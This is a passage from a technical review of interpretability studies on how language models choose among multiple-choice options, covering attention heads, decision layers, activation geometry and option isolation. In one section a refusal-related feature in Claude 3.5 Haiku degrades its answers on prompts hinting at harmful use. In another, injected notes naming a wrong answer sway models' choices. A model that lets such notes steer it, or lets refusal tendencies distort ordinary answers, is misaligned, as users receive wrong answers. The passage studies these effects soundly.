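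This is good evidence that the models can use a pointer. But training searches for a subspace that behaves as the hypothesis predicts, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for a direction chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues also dropped every question that the model got wrong, so their results don't show what happens to the pointer when the model answers incorrectly.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced how the choice reaches the final position. They tested models from four families on questions with and without a text arguing for a wrong option. In each model, one or two heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. These heads attend mainly to the newline that ends an option, much like Chinchilla's content gatherers. Their outputs form four clusters, one per option, and the newline activations already form matching clusters before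 the heads read them. The heads therefore seem to copy a code for the option's identity.

Which newline a head attends to depends largely on one direction in the activations at the newlines. When the researchers increased the signal along this direction for one option, the models chose that option more often. In Llama-3 8B, they also replaced the main head's attention weights with those from the run without the persuasive text, leaving the rest of the head unchanged. This raised the probability of the right option by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for replacing the head's entire output, so nearly all of the head's effect came from where it attended. The same head ranked first of 1,024 in a test where added text gave the model a good reason to change its answer, so its role isn't limited to persuasion.

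These results fit what Wong and colleagues found at the option boundary, where one direction predicted correctness and the rest of the activation linked the option to its letter or position. On this account, the correctness direction determines which newline the head reads, and the rest of the activation determines what it copies. It is unclear whether the copied information represents the option's position ("second") or its letter ("B"), because Sun and colleagues used the labels A to D throughout.

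### The layer where the letter appears

In *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer they ranked the four letters by their scores. Let r(ℓ) be the average rank at layer ℓ of the letter that the model finally outputs, with 1 as the top rank. The hard decision layer is the layer at which this rank improves most:

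hard decision layer = the ℓ with the largest r(ℓ−1) − r(ℓ)

For Qwen3 4B on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts, the average rank fell from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25. Random ordering would give 2.5. The next table shows how often the top-ranked letter was right on the same questions.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
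| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |

The largest jump in accuracy was on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, where Qwen went from 26% to 87%. Each model's hard decision layer was the same on at least three of the four data sets. On SuperGPQA, the most difficult data set, it was layer 23 for Llama and layer 33 for Granite. Each data set had only 100 questions, so the accuracies have standard errors of up to five percentage points.

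The layer did not change with the number of options. With three, four and five options, it stayed at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama, while accuracy after that layer fell from 78% to 70% to 64% in Qwen and from 62% to 59% to 55% in Llama. We would expect this if the layer fetches a choice regardless of how many options there are.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that up to 43.75% of layers could be removed without much loss on multiple-choice questions. This figure comes from Llama, where 14 of the 32 layers come after layer 18. They report no experiment in which they removed these layers, and their accuracy results for Llama are evidence against the suggestion. On QASC, Llama's accuracy was 59% after the hard decision layer and 74% at the end, so stopping early would lower it by about 15 points. On CommonsenseQA, the drop would be 17 points. Qwen is a better candidate for removing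 layers. It has 11 layers after its hard decision layer, or 31% of the total, and would lose about two points without them when the labels are A to D. With the labels i, ii, iii and iv, its accuracy would fall from 77% to 57%. The paper warns that the last layers become essential when the prompt format changes.

The name "hard decision layer" is also too strong. The logit lens shows when a letter becomes readable at the final position, and in Olmo that happened after the layer that determined the answer. The model may have evaluated the options even earlier, at their own tokens. The most influential heads that Sun and colleagues found are in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B and layer 24 of Qwen3 4B, which are closely related to two models in the table. The hard decision layer paper numbers layers from one. If Sun and colleagues number them from zero, as many researchers do, their layers match the hard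 decision layers exactly, and the sudden jump in accuracy probably happens when a few heads move the choice to the final position.

### When the heads attend to the wrong option

The same step can go wrong even when the model has recognised the right option. Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature still favoured the right option in about 93% of cases, including at least 58 of the roughly 67 questions the model got wrong.

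Heads at the end of the prompt normally attend more to the newline after the right option. With the harmful statement, they attended to the newlines after both options about equally, and often slightly more to the one after the wrong option. This ruled out an explanation Goel and colleagues had considered, that the heads still fetched the right option and a later part of the model then reversed the answer. The attention pattern also fits the accuracy of 48.1%, which is close to chance for two options. On average, the preference for the right option disappeared without turning into a preference for the wrong one.

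The cause was a second influence on the same heads. A feature linked to refusing a request and offering an alternative became active in the queries and reduced attention to tokens with features for harmful content. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The results are preliminary and come from one model, but the intervention is strong evidence that attention selects the option and that something other than correctness can influence that selection.

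### What a wrong letter shows

A wrong letter can mean that the model misjudged the options, that its heads fetched the wrong one, or that it failed to connect the right one with its label. Chinchilla's smaller versions probably had the last problem. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, but reached 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the options instead of the letters. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% with letters and 65% with text. The researchers also asked the models which option was identical to a given word fragment, which requires no knowledge. Only the largest version did better than chance, although the smaller ones had learned to answer with one of the four letters.

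The colour task of Wiegreffe and colleagues serves the same purpose. All their models always named the right colour when they could write the word, so any mistake with letters must come from the format. They also tested saved copies of the base Olmo 7B model from different points in training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy with letters rose from near chance to nearly 100%, while some of these copies still did poorly on harder benchmarks. Before that point, a test with letters would have measured mainly the model's inability to answer by letter.

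Many of the finished models were nearly perfect on colours but made many mistakes on MMLU and HellaSwag, so those mistakes probably had more to do with the questions than with the letters. The choice of symbols can still matter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, attention in the heads that copy the option's symbol varied with the set of symbols.

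Even a small failure rate can affect research on internal signals. Suppose a model identifies the right option in 80% of questions, but in a random 10% of all questions it loses track of the labels and picks one of the four letters by chance. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 74.5%. In 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 6% of questions, it identifies the right option but outputs a wrong letter, and these make up almost a quarter of its wrong answers. A perfect probe for option correctness would still rank the right option first in these questions, so it could not predict the errors.

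Asking for the option's text as well as its letter would expose many of these cases. A good score on the colour task is a weaker safeguard because it shows only that the model can handle the labels when the question is easy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found smaller gaps between the letters' logits on harder data sets, even when the model answered correctly, so a slight preference for one letter could more easily change the answer.

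## What does the geometry of activations show about options being compared?

Patching changes a few activations at a time, so it can show that one head carries the choice to the final position, but not how a model arranges the question and the options overall at a given layer. Eliasof tried to show this by measuring how the activations at all the positions in a prompt relate to one another. The paper concludes that models first compress the whole prompt into a few directions and then build a structure in which they compare the options.

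### Token covariance maps

Let H be the table of activations at one layer, with a row for each of the T tokens and a column for each of the D numbers in an activation. Eliasof subtracts the average row from every row, which removes whatever all the tokens have in common, and calculates

C = (1/D) · H Hᵀ

from the centred table. C has T rows and T columns. Its entry for two tokens is positive if their activations differ from the average in similar ways, negative if they differ in opposite ways, and near zero if the differences are unrelated.

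For example, take three tokens with the two-number activations (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The average is (2, 2), so the centred activations are (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2), and the map is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Token 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Centring always makes each row sum to zero, so every token must covary negatively with some of the others.

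The eigenvalues of C measure how much of the variation lies along each of its independent directions. Here they are 3, 1 and 0, so the directions have 75%, 25% and 0% of the variation. Effective rank turns such shares p_i into a single number:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of exactly 4. With shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, one direction has most of the variation, so the sum in the brackets is 0.59 and the effective rank is about 1.8. The effective rank for the three tokens above is about 1.75.

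Each row and column of the map belongs to a token, so Eliasof can also cut it into blocks, such as the block for the tokens of "dolphin" against those of "shark". The strength of a block is the average absolute covariance between the tokens of its two parts:

S(A, B) = average of |C_ij| over all i in A and j in B

The context-option measure averages S over context-option pairs. The within-option measure averages S between each option and itself, and the between-option measure averages S over all pairs of different options. The cross/self ratio is the between-option measure divided by the within-option measure at the last layer. If the average is 0.2 between tokens of different animals and 0.5 among tokens of the same animal, the ratio is 0.4. Eliasof treats a larger ratio as a sign of stronger interaction between the options.

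### Compression and re-expansion

The main analysis covers 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model was given 120 questions from every benchmark except COPA, which supplied 100. That makes 1,420 prompts per model and 19,880 prompt-model observations.

In the early layers, the variation is spread over many directions. Effective rank, which measures this spread, then falls to a minimum and rises again by an average of 23.2. The minimum was between the first and last layers in 99.97% of the observations. After the rise, the blocks stand out in the map in a pattern that depends on the task. Yes-or-no questions about a passage have strong context-option blocks, questions about everyday procedures have strong within-option blocks, and knowledge and text-completion questions have stronger between-option blocks.

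The compression can come very early, although the paper places it in the middle layers. On a relative depth scale where 0 is the output of the first layer and 1 that of the last, the minimum in Qwen2.5-7B is near 0.11, which is the fourth of its 28 layers. Eliasof also scored the options from the activations at nine depths, and accuracy was highest near 0.74, around layer 21. Accuracy also peaked well after the compression in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B.

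This timing fits the late hard decision layer that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found in Qwen3 4B. But the accuracy curve only shows the depth at which the model best predicts the right option's text relative to the others. It can't show when a comparison takes place, because Eliasof scored each option's text at its own place in the list, so the shark's score cannot depend on the animals after it.

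Effective rank also falls and then rises when there are no options to compare. Eliasof removed the options from multiple-choice questions and had three models write free answers. Two of the models also solved mathematics problems, wrote programs and answered questions about scientific papers. The fall and rise occurred in all 140 combinations of model, task and stage of the answer, so the pattern can't be specific to choosing from a list.

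### One very large activation

A simpler explanation for the compression comes from Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In many models, the activation at the first token suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Researchers call this a massive activation. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and θ_i the angle between the first token's activation x_0 and another token's activation x_i. The variation along the direction of x_0 is

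M + Σ |x_i|² cos² θ_i ≥ M

The leading direction has at least as much variation as any other, including the direction of the first token's activation vector. Its share of the total is therefore at least M / (M + R), where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If the first of 100 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.99%, and the effective rank is practically 1 regardless of what the other 99 tokens contain.

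This calculation does not centre the activations, but centring them makes little difference. In the example, the average activation is about 10 times as long as an ordinary one and points in the same direction as the first token's activation. Subtracting the average leaves the first token's activation almost as long as before and shifts all the others in the opposite direction, so nearly all the variation still lies along one line.

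Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token. The entropy of the shares, which is the exponent in effective rank, then stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation develops in several steps, and removing all of them eliminated the compression. Near the end of the network, the lengths become more equal, which allows the rank to rise again.

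*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B to the feed-forward parts of layers 4 and 5, and found that layers 27 and 28 cancel them. This matches the minimum that Eliasof reports at layer 4, although Eliasof sampled only nine depths, so the true minimum could be a few layers away. Massive activations also explain why the compression depends so little on the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the massive activation in Qwen3-4B always appears at layer 7 and has nearly the same direction for different inputs.

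Eliasof does not test this explanation directly. One control that comes close rescales every centred activation to the same length, and the map still had an interior minimum in 91.3% of cases. This doesn't rule out the size of the activations as the cause, because centring comes before the rescaling and has already pushed all the ordinary tokens in the same direction. In the example, about 99% of the squared length of each ordinary token's centred activation lies along that direction, and rescaling doesn't change that share. Leaving out the first token before centring would be a much better control.

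If the massive activation is the main cause, we can learn little from compression about what happens to the options. The activations for shark and dolphin may be as different as before, with their differences too small to affect the eigenvalue shares. In support of this, Wong and colleagues found that a probe could read option correctness from the middle layers of the models they studied, where, according to Eliasof's account, the prompt would be compressed into a few directions. The late rise in rank may likewise expose differences between tokens that were there all along, rather than mark a new stage of processing.

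### Do the late layers compare the options?

The late blocks could still reflect a comparison, whatever causes the compression. But covariance measures similarity, so the map doesn't show whether one option influenced another. The map is symmetric, with the same entry for shark and dolphin as for dolphin and shark, whereas influence in these models can only run from earlier tokens to later ones. "Great white shark" and "rainbow trout" are both fish, so their activations would probably be similar even if the model had read them in separate prompts.

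Taking absolute values adds to the problem because two options that differ from the average in opposite directions count as interacting just as strongly as two similar ones, and centring guarantees some negative covariances. A massive activation can also produce a high cross/self ratio by itself. In the example with 100 tokens, the ordinary tokens all covary strongly because they lie on the opposite side of the average from the first token. Tokens in different options then covary about as much as tokens in the same option, so the ratio is close to 1. This matters less at the last layer, where the massive activation has mostly disappeared.

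Eliasof ran many controls, mostly on two or three models. The table shows how some changes to the prompt affected the compressed layers and the late blocks. Overlap is the number of layers compressed under both prompts, divided by the number compressed under at least one.

| Change to the prompt | Overlap of compressed layers | Late structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to inspect the options instead of selecting one | 0.996 | No clear difference |
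| Put placeholders of similar length in place of the options | 0.947 | Between-option rise lower by 0.33, cross/self rise lower by 0.07 |
| Replace a wrong option with an irrelevant one | 0.982 | Cross/self ratio lower by about 0.11 |
| Change the order of the options | 0.998 | Little change |

The inspection prompts are the most direct test because they differ from the selection prompts only in the instruction. Compression had its minimum at the same layer for both. The late blocks, which matter more for the claim about comparison, did not clearly differ either. The cross/self ratio rose by 0.007 more with the selection prompt (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.036). So the late structure does not depend on being told to choose. It could still come from a comparison, since a model might compare the options whatever the instruction. All three models were also base models, which are not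 specially trained to follow instructions, so the change may have had little effect on them. Repeating the test with instruction-tuned models would help check this.

The results with placeholders show that the late structure depends on what the options contain, not just on the presence of a list, and the results with irrelevant options support this. But a model that processed each option separately would also respond to both changes, because placeholders and irrelevant options produce different activations from real ones. An irrelevant option also has less in common with the rest, which could lower the between-option covariance even if the model doesn't compare the options.

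Token and character counts, the number and length of the options, and the average size of the activations together explain 62% of the variation in how far effective rank rises after its minimum, but only 5% of the variation in where the minimum lies. A larger rise on one benchmark than on another may therefore mean little. The option blocks, however, were stronger than random blocks of the same shape, especially in the middle and late layers, so their shape can't explain their strength.

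To test whether the late structure reflects meaning, Eliasof used questions such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" One edit changed "left of" to "right of", which made Bob the correct answer. The other replaced the names with Clara and David, so the first person named was still the correct answer. Both edits kept the number of tokens the same. Reversing the relation changed the late structure more than replacing the names did, in 30 sets of prompts for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B.

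Length cannot explain this difference, but the change in which option is labeled correct might. The measure here keeps the signs of the covariances and subtracts the context's covariance with the wrong option from its covariance with the right one. If the context's covariance were 0.3 with Alice and 0.1 with Bob, changing the right answer from Alice to Bob would move the measure from 0.2 to −0.2 even if no activation had changed. Eliasof acknowledges that the effect includes this relabeling. In a broader test with ordinary questions, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes altered the late structure more than changing its meaning did.

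Adding a copy of a wrong option could lower accuracy markedly while the late blocks hardly changed. This is a further reason to doubt that the between-option blocks represent the comparison that determines the answer, since we would then expect them to change when the choice does.

### Editing the compressed layers

Eliasof also changed the activations to see whether the compressed layers matter for what follows. The first method, low-rank truncation, keeps only the leading directions of the map at one layer. If the columns of U are the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the new activations are

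H_new = U Uᵀ H

For a 200-token prompt, keeping 25% means r = 50. Truncating this much at the compressed layer lowered the final cross/self ratio by 0.12 and accuracy with letters by 7.2 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 10.5). Truncation within three layers of the minimum lowered the ratio more than truncation six layers away.

The damage doesn't show that the removed directions have a special role. Random noise of the same total size lowered the ratio by 0.018 more than truncation did, and there was no clear difference when truncation kept 50% of the directions. Random projections did less damage. The edit with the largest effect was within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings, and truncation reduced accuracy more than every control in only two. Eliasof therefore claims only that the compressed region contributes to the later structure.

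Part of the damage could also come from side effects of truncation. Truncation turns the activation at each position into a mixture of the activations at all positions, so information from later options can enter earlier ones, which never happens in normal use. The formula as written also removes the average activation, because the rows of C sum to zero and the leading eigenvectors therefore contain none of the average.

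The second method changes a single option. Suppose the original prompt has "rainbow trout" as option C, and a paired prompt has "spotted hyena" there, with the same number of tokens. Eliasof copied only the hyena's activations at one layer into the run on the original prompt, then appended the full text of each original option and the replacement to the prompt and compared their average log-probabilities per token. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, copying at the compressed layer raised the replacement's average log-probability by 3.7 relative to the best original option, a factor of about 40 in probability per token. The replacement became the model's top choice in 9.9% of cases (confidence interval 3.3% to 18.1%).

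This is good evidence that later layers use the content of the option's activations. Copying an unrelated option or adding noise of the same size had much smaller effects, by about 3.5 and 3.7. But two other controls suggest that much of the effect has little to do with choosing. Editing an equally long stretch of the prompt outside the options reduced the effect by only 0.5 and 0.6. Pasting the hyena into the context or the instruction must therefore have raised its score almost as much as pasting it into slot C. The likely reason is that models readily repeat recent text in the prompt, and the hyena is available to copy only after the edit.

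Even without this problem, the experiment would not test whether the model processes the options jointly, because it measures the score of the option that changed. A model that scored each option separately would also give slot C a different score when its content changed. A proper test would use the log-odds between the dolphin and the octopus, two options that the edit does not change. The existing patching runs already score every original option, so they could provide these log-odds.

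### The dimension of the final position

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. In their study of 28 models, the dimension of the activations rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls.

They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. A tangled thread in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. The estimators use distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r to the power d, so in high dimensions a small increase in distance adds many more neighbours.

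Let T_j be the distance from an activation to its jth nearest neighbour. The maximum likelihood estimator compares the kth neighbour with all the closer ones:

d = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ (over j < k) log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹

The result is an estimate for the surroundings of one activation, and averaging over all activations gives an estimate for the whole set. A second method, TwoNN, uses only the ratio μ = T_2 / T_1. Its distribution is

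P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

so half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/d). This is 2 in one dimension and only 1.07 in ten. The third method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, here the 20th and the 40th, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

Joshi and colleagues applied these methods to the activations at the final position, with hundreds or thousands of questions per data set. The estimated dimensions ranged from about 5 to 38, although the activations have 768 to 4,096 numbers in most of the models. The rise and fall was clearest in the output of the feed-forward parts, while the dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly. When they applied the logit lens to the residual stream, accuracy tended to rise sharply just after the peak in dimension, though they stress that this link is a correlation. The pattern was pronounced on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of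 an event, and less so on science questions from MMLU.

Joshi and colleagues' results are compatible with Eliasof's because the two studies describe different sets of points. Eliasof measures how the variation among all the tokens of one prompt is divided among directions, while Joshi and colleagues measure how many coordinates are needed to describe the positions of one token from each of many prompts. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) helps connect the two. It applied neighbour-based estimators to all the tokens of one prompt at a time, using 2,244 ordinary texts of 1,024 tokens each.

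| Study | Points | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasof | All tokens of one prompt | Effective rank | Falls, then rises |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Intrinsic dimension | Peaks in early to middle layers |
| Joshi and colleagues | Final token of many prompts | Intrinsic dimension | Rises, then falls |

The choice of measure alone can therefore reverse the pattern. Massive activations may explain why. One very large activation can account for nearly all the variation in a prompt and bring the effective rank close to 1. An estimate of intrinsic dimension based on neighbours changes little, because the activation affects only one distant point among a thousand and the distances between the other tokens stay the same. A prompt can thus have an effective rank near 1 and an intrinsic dimension near 10 at the same layer.

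The measured dimension also depends on which activations researchers choose. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a text raised the dimension within the prompt, whereas earlier work on the final tokens of many prompts found that shuffling lowered it. We therefore can't interpret a fall in dimension without knowing which activations the researchers measured and how.

At the final position, the dimension may fall late because the model has to output one of a few letters. Much of the earlier variation in activations, which can come from each question's topic and wording, no longer matters by then. This agrees with the patching evidence that the choice reaches the final position in the middle or late layers and then becomes a letter. But a model that scored each animal separately and then picked the highest score would also need to output a letter, so its activations could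 show the same fall in dimension. To tell whether a model compares the options or scores them separately, a researcher could stop the options from attending to one another and check whether the answers change.

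## Do the options influence one another, and does that help accuracy?

Researchers can stop the options from attending to one another by changing the attention mask, a table of ones and zeros that determines which tokens each token can attend to. If the model's accuracy depends on the options influencing one another, this change should lower it.

### Hiding the options from each other

Suppose the mammal question has only two options, "white shark" and "bottlenose dolphin", and that the question and "Answer" are one token each. In the mask below, a 1 means the token in that row can attend to the token in that column. The numbers in brackets are position numbers, which the model uses to place each token in the text.

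| | Question (1) | white (2) | shark (3) | bottlenose (2) | dolphin (3) | Answer (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottlenose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dolphin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an ordinary mask, "bottlenose" and "dolphin" could also attend to "white" and "shark", and the positions would run from 1 to 6. Here they cannot, both options start at position 2, and the count resumes after the longest option. Without the shared position numbers, the model could still distinguish the first option from the second. With both changes, swapping the shark and the dolphin does not change the output.

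Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, isolates the options from one another in existing models without retraining them. They also gave each model ordinary prompts with the options in their original order and in reverse. They then compared the method's accuracy with a range whose bottom was the share of questions the model answered correctly in both orders and whose top was the share it answered correctly in at least one. On CommonsenseQA, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct scored within this range. On MMLU, they ran some models with all 24 orders, and Llama 3 did as badly with isolated options as with the worst order.

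Accuracy might fall when later options can't draw on earlier ones, for three reasons: the model loses information from the earlier options, it does less computation, and its activations differ from those in training. Only the first reason involves comparing options, so a drop in a model not trained with this restriction is weak evidence that comparison helps.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) therefore trained models with a similar mask. It also lets prompt tokens attend in both directions, so the question can attend to the options, but the options still can't attend to each other. Egressy and Stühmer trained Gemma 2B separately on four benchmarks and tested several intermediate designs. The table gives accuracy averaged over different option orders for three designs, all with attention in both directions.

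| Benchmark | Options visible to each other, ordinary positions | Options visible to each other, shared positions | Options isolated, shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.6% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| SIQA | 74.4% | 71.2% | 75.4% |

With shared positions, isolating the options raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points. But without isolation, shared positions seriously handicap the model. If "white" and "bottlenose" are both at position 2, "shark" and "dolphin" are both at position 3, and all four can attend to each other, the model can't determine which words belong together. The design with ordinary positions is a fairer comparison, and accuracy with isolation was only 0.1 to 1.6 points higher. So Gemma 2B's accuracy didn't fall when its options could no longer attend to each other, though the model may still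 have compared them when it generated the answer.

### Sensitivity to order is not the same as interaction

Set-Based Prompting and Set-LLM both guarantee that the order of the options cannot affect the answer, whereas ordinary models often change their answer when the options are reordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) rotated the options through every position and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. On MMLU, the choice changed on 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5 7B and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. On ARC-Challenge, the figures ranged from 6% to 30%.

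Similar accuracy across answer positions can hide this instability. When Llama reasoned before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its choice still changed on 53% of the questions.

In the Set-LLM experiments, Gemma 2B with the ordinary mask averaged 55.2% accuracy on ARC-Challenge across all orders of the options, even after training on that benchmark. It answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. With the isolating mask, both figures were 57.8%.

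None of this proves that the options interact. A model could judge each animal separately and add a bonus for its slot:

s_m = f(question, option m, slot of option m)

Such a model would change its answers when the options were reordered, even though no option affected another. In an ordinary prompt, moving an option changes both its position and which options come before it, so the two effects are hard to separate.

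Options can also interact in a model that ignores their order. In the mask above, the "Answer" token reads both options, so a third animal would take some of its attention from the other two. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, measured effects of this kind on five sets of questions by adding an irrelevant option to each question, a form of the log-odds test. Let p_i be the probability of an original option before the addition and p′_i its probability afterwards, with each set rescaled to sum to one. The drift is

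D = ½ · Σ |p_i − p′_i|

It is zero only if the log-odds between the original options have not changed. The researchers also tried ten irrelevant options per question and counted the questions where at least one of them made the model switch from one original option to another.

| Method | Drift in points, Gemma 4 12B / Qwen3-8B | Questions with a switch, Gemma 4 12B / Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, trained | 3.8 / 4.0 | 12% / 12% |
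| Set-Based Prompting, untrained | 9.8 / 9.2 | 34% / 29% |
| Set-LLM, trained | 3.4 / 3.8 | 11% / 16% |
| Prism-1, trained | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% |

The options therefore influence one another in both order-independent designs. The result for letters is harder to interpret because an option added at the start or in the middle changes the letters of the options after it. When Teng and colleagues put the new option last, which leaves the other letters unchanged, the model switched answers only 2% to 3% of the time. In an ordinary prompt, an irrelevant option seems to affect the answer mostly by moving the others. The remaining influence must arise after the list, since the tokens of earlier options cannot attend to the last one.

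An option with relevant content can affect the model's answers much more. Some added options were written as notes to the model that named a wrong answer as the correct one. In the letter format, these notes moved 23% of Gemma's answers and 10% of Qwen's to the named option. With Set-Based Prompting, they moved 55% and 31%.

Prism-1 has zero drift because no token in it ever reads two options. The question ends by asking whether the following candidate is correct, and each option follows in its own block, starting at the same position number. The score comes from the last token of the block:

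s_m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the dolphin and 0.2 for each of the other three animals, and "no" the remaining probability in each case. The odds are 4 for the dolphin and 0.25 for each of the others, so the softmax gives the dolphin a probability of 4 / 4.75 = 0.84. This is also the correct probability if the four judgements are independent and exactly one option is right. Teng and colleagues use a theorem by the psychologist Duncan Luce to show that the probabilities must be a softmax of separately computed scores if every option has a positive probability and the log-odds between any two options stay the same when the options are reordered or another is added.

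### Does isolation cost accuracy?

Published results appear to conflict on whether attention between options helps accuracy. Teng and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 5.2 points in Gemma and 2.9 in Qwen when they let the options attend to each other. Hanna and Feng review earlier experiments and conclude that isolating the options may have a drawback because the model can no longer compare them. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, write that models trained with attention between options "lose comparative calibration" without it.

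The drop of 5.2 and 2.9 points probably has little to do with comparison. The variant that let the options attend to each other also made the model process the whole prompt in both directions, which Gemma and Qwen had never done in training. Teng and colleagues attribute the drop to this. Before any further training, a design of this kind answered only 23% and 20% of their validation questions correctly. After training, it came within 2.2 points of the letter format on two of the data sets but was 16 and 12 points behind on JevBench, which had no training data.

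In a cleaner test, they kept the normal left-to-right processing and added a channel that gave each option access to the last tokens of the others, with a gate that training could open or close. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points in both models, and the gates stayed at about 4% of full strength. When they forced the gates open in Gemma, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

A small extra network that could compare the final activations of all the options scored 0.9 and 0.7 points higher. Teng and colleagues attribute this to extra capacity for scoring each option, since adding an irrelevant option never changed the choice among the original ones. But a network that usefully compared the options would presumably also ignore irrelevant ones, so this test can't rule out that it compared the plausible ones. The gains were small and came mostly from the 139 questions in JevBench.

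Hanna and Feng asked models to score one option at a time from 0 to 100, without showing them the others. In three of eight combinations of model and benchmark, this was more accurate than answering with all the options visible. On MMLU, scoring the options separately lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 59.1% to 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 81.8% to 82.5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

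Coarse scores explain some of the losses. Llama's scores were nearly always multiples of ten, and on 21% of the MMLU questions a tie-break decided whether its answer was right. Depending on how ties were broken, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 47% to 68%, and Qwen's from 60% to 78%. Both ranges include the model's accuracy with all options visible, so we can't tell from these results whether either model lost accuracy by not comparing the options.

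Scoring options in isolation reduced accuracy most clearly on the 78 MMLU questions with options like "all of the above", by 12 to 23 points in all four models. On the other 1,062 questions, the published figures imply that GPT-4.1 mini was about 2.4 points more accurate with isolated options, while Qwen was still about 6 points less accurate.

Ahmmed and Tuhin studied Laya-421M, an encoder that reads the question and all the options in both directions. They blocked attention between the options and trained small additions to the model, less than 0.1% of its size, on 480 questions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 78% in one run and averaged 74.3% over three others.

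The amount of training for isolation accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Model | Training with isolated options | Accuracy, options visible together | Accuracy, options isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Laya-421M | 480 questions | 88% | 74–78% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Prism-1 | 9,100 questions | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Prism-1 | 9,100 questions | 77.9% | 78.0% |

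The Prism-1 rows are fair comparisons because the model that sees all the options had the same training data as the model it is compared with. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The kind of model probably matters as well. In Gemma and Qwen, an isolated option looks exactly like an ordinary prompt with a single candidate answer, and their training data included plenty of such text. Laya was trained only on options presented together, so the mask made its input less like its training data. Separating this effect from that of the amount of training would require training both kinds of model on the same questions.

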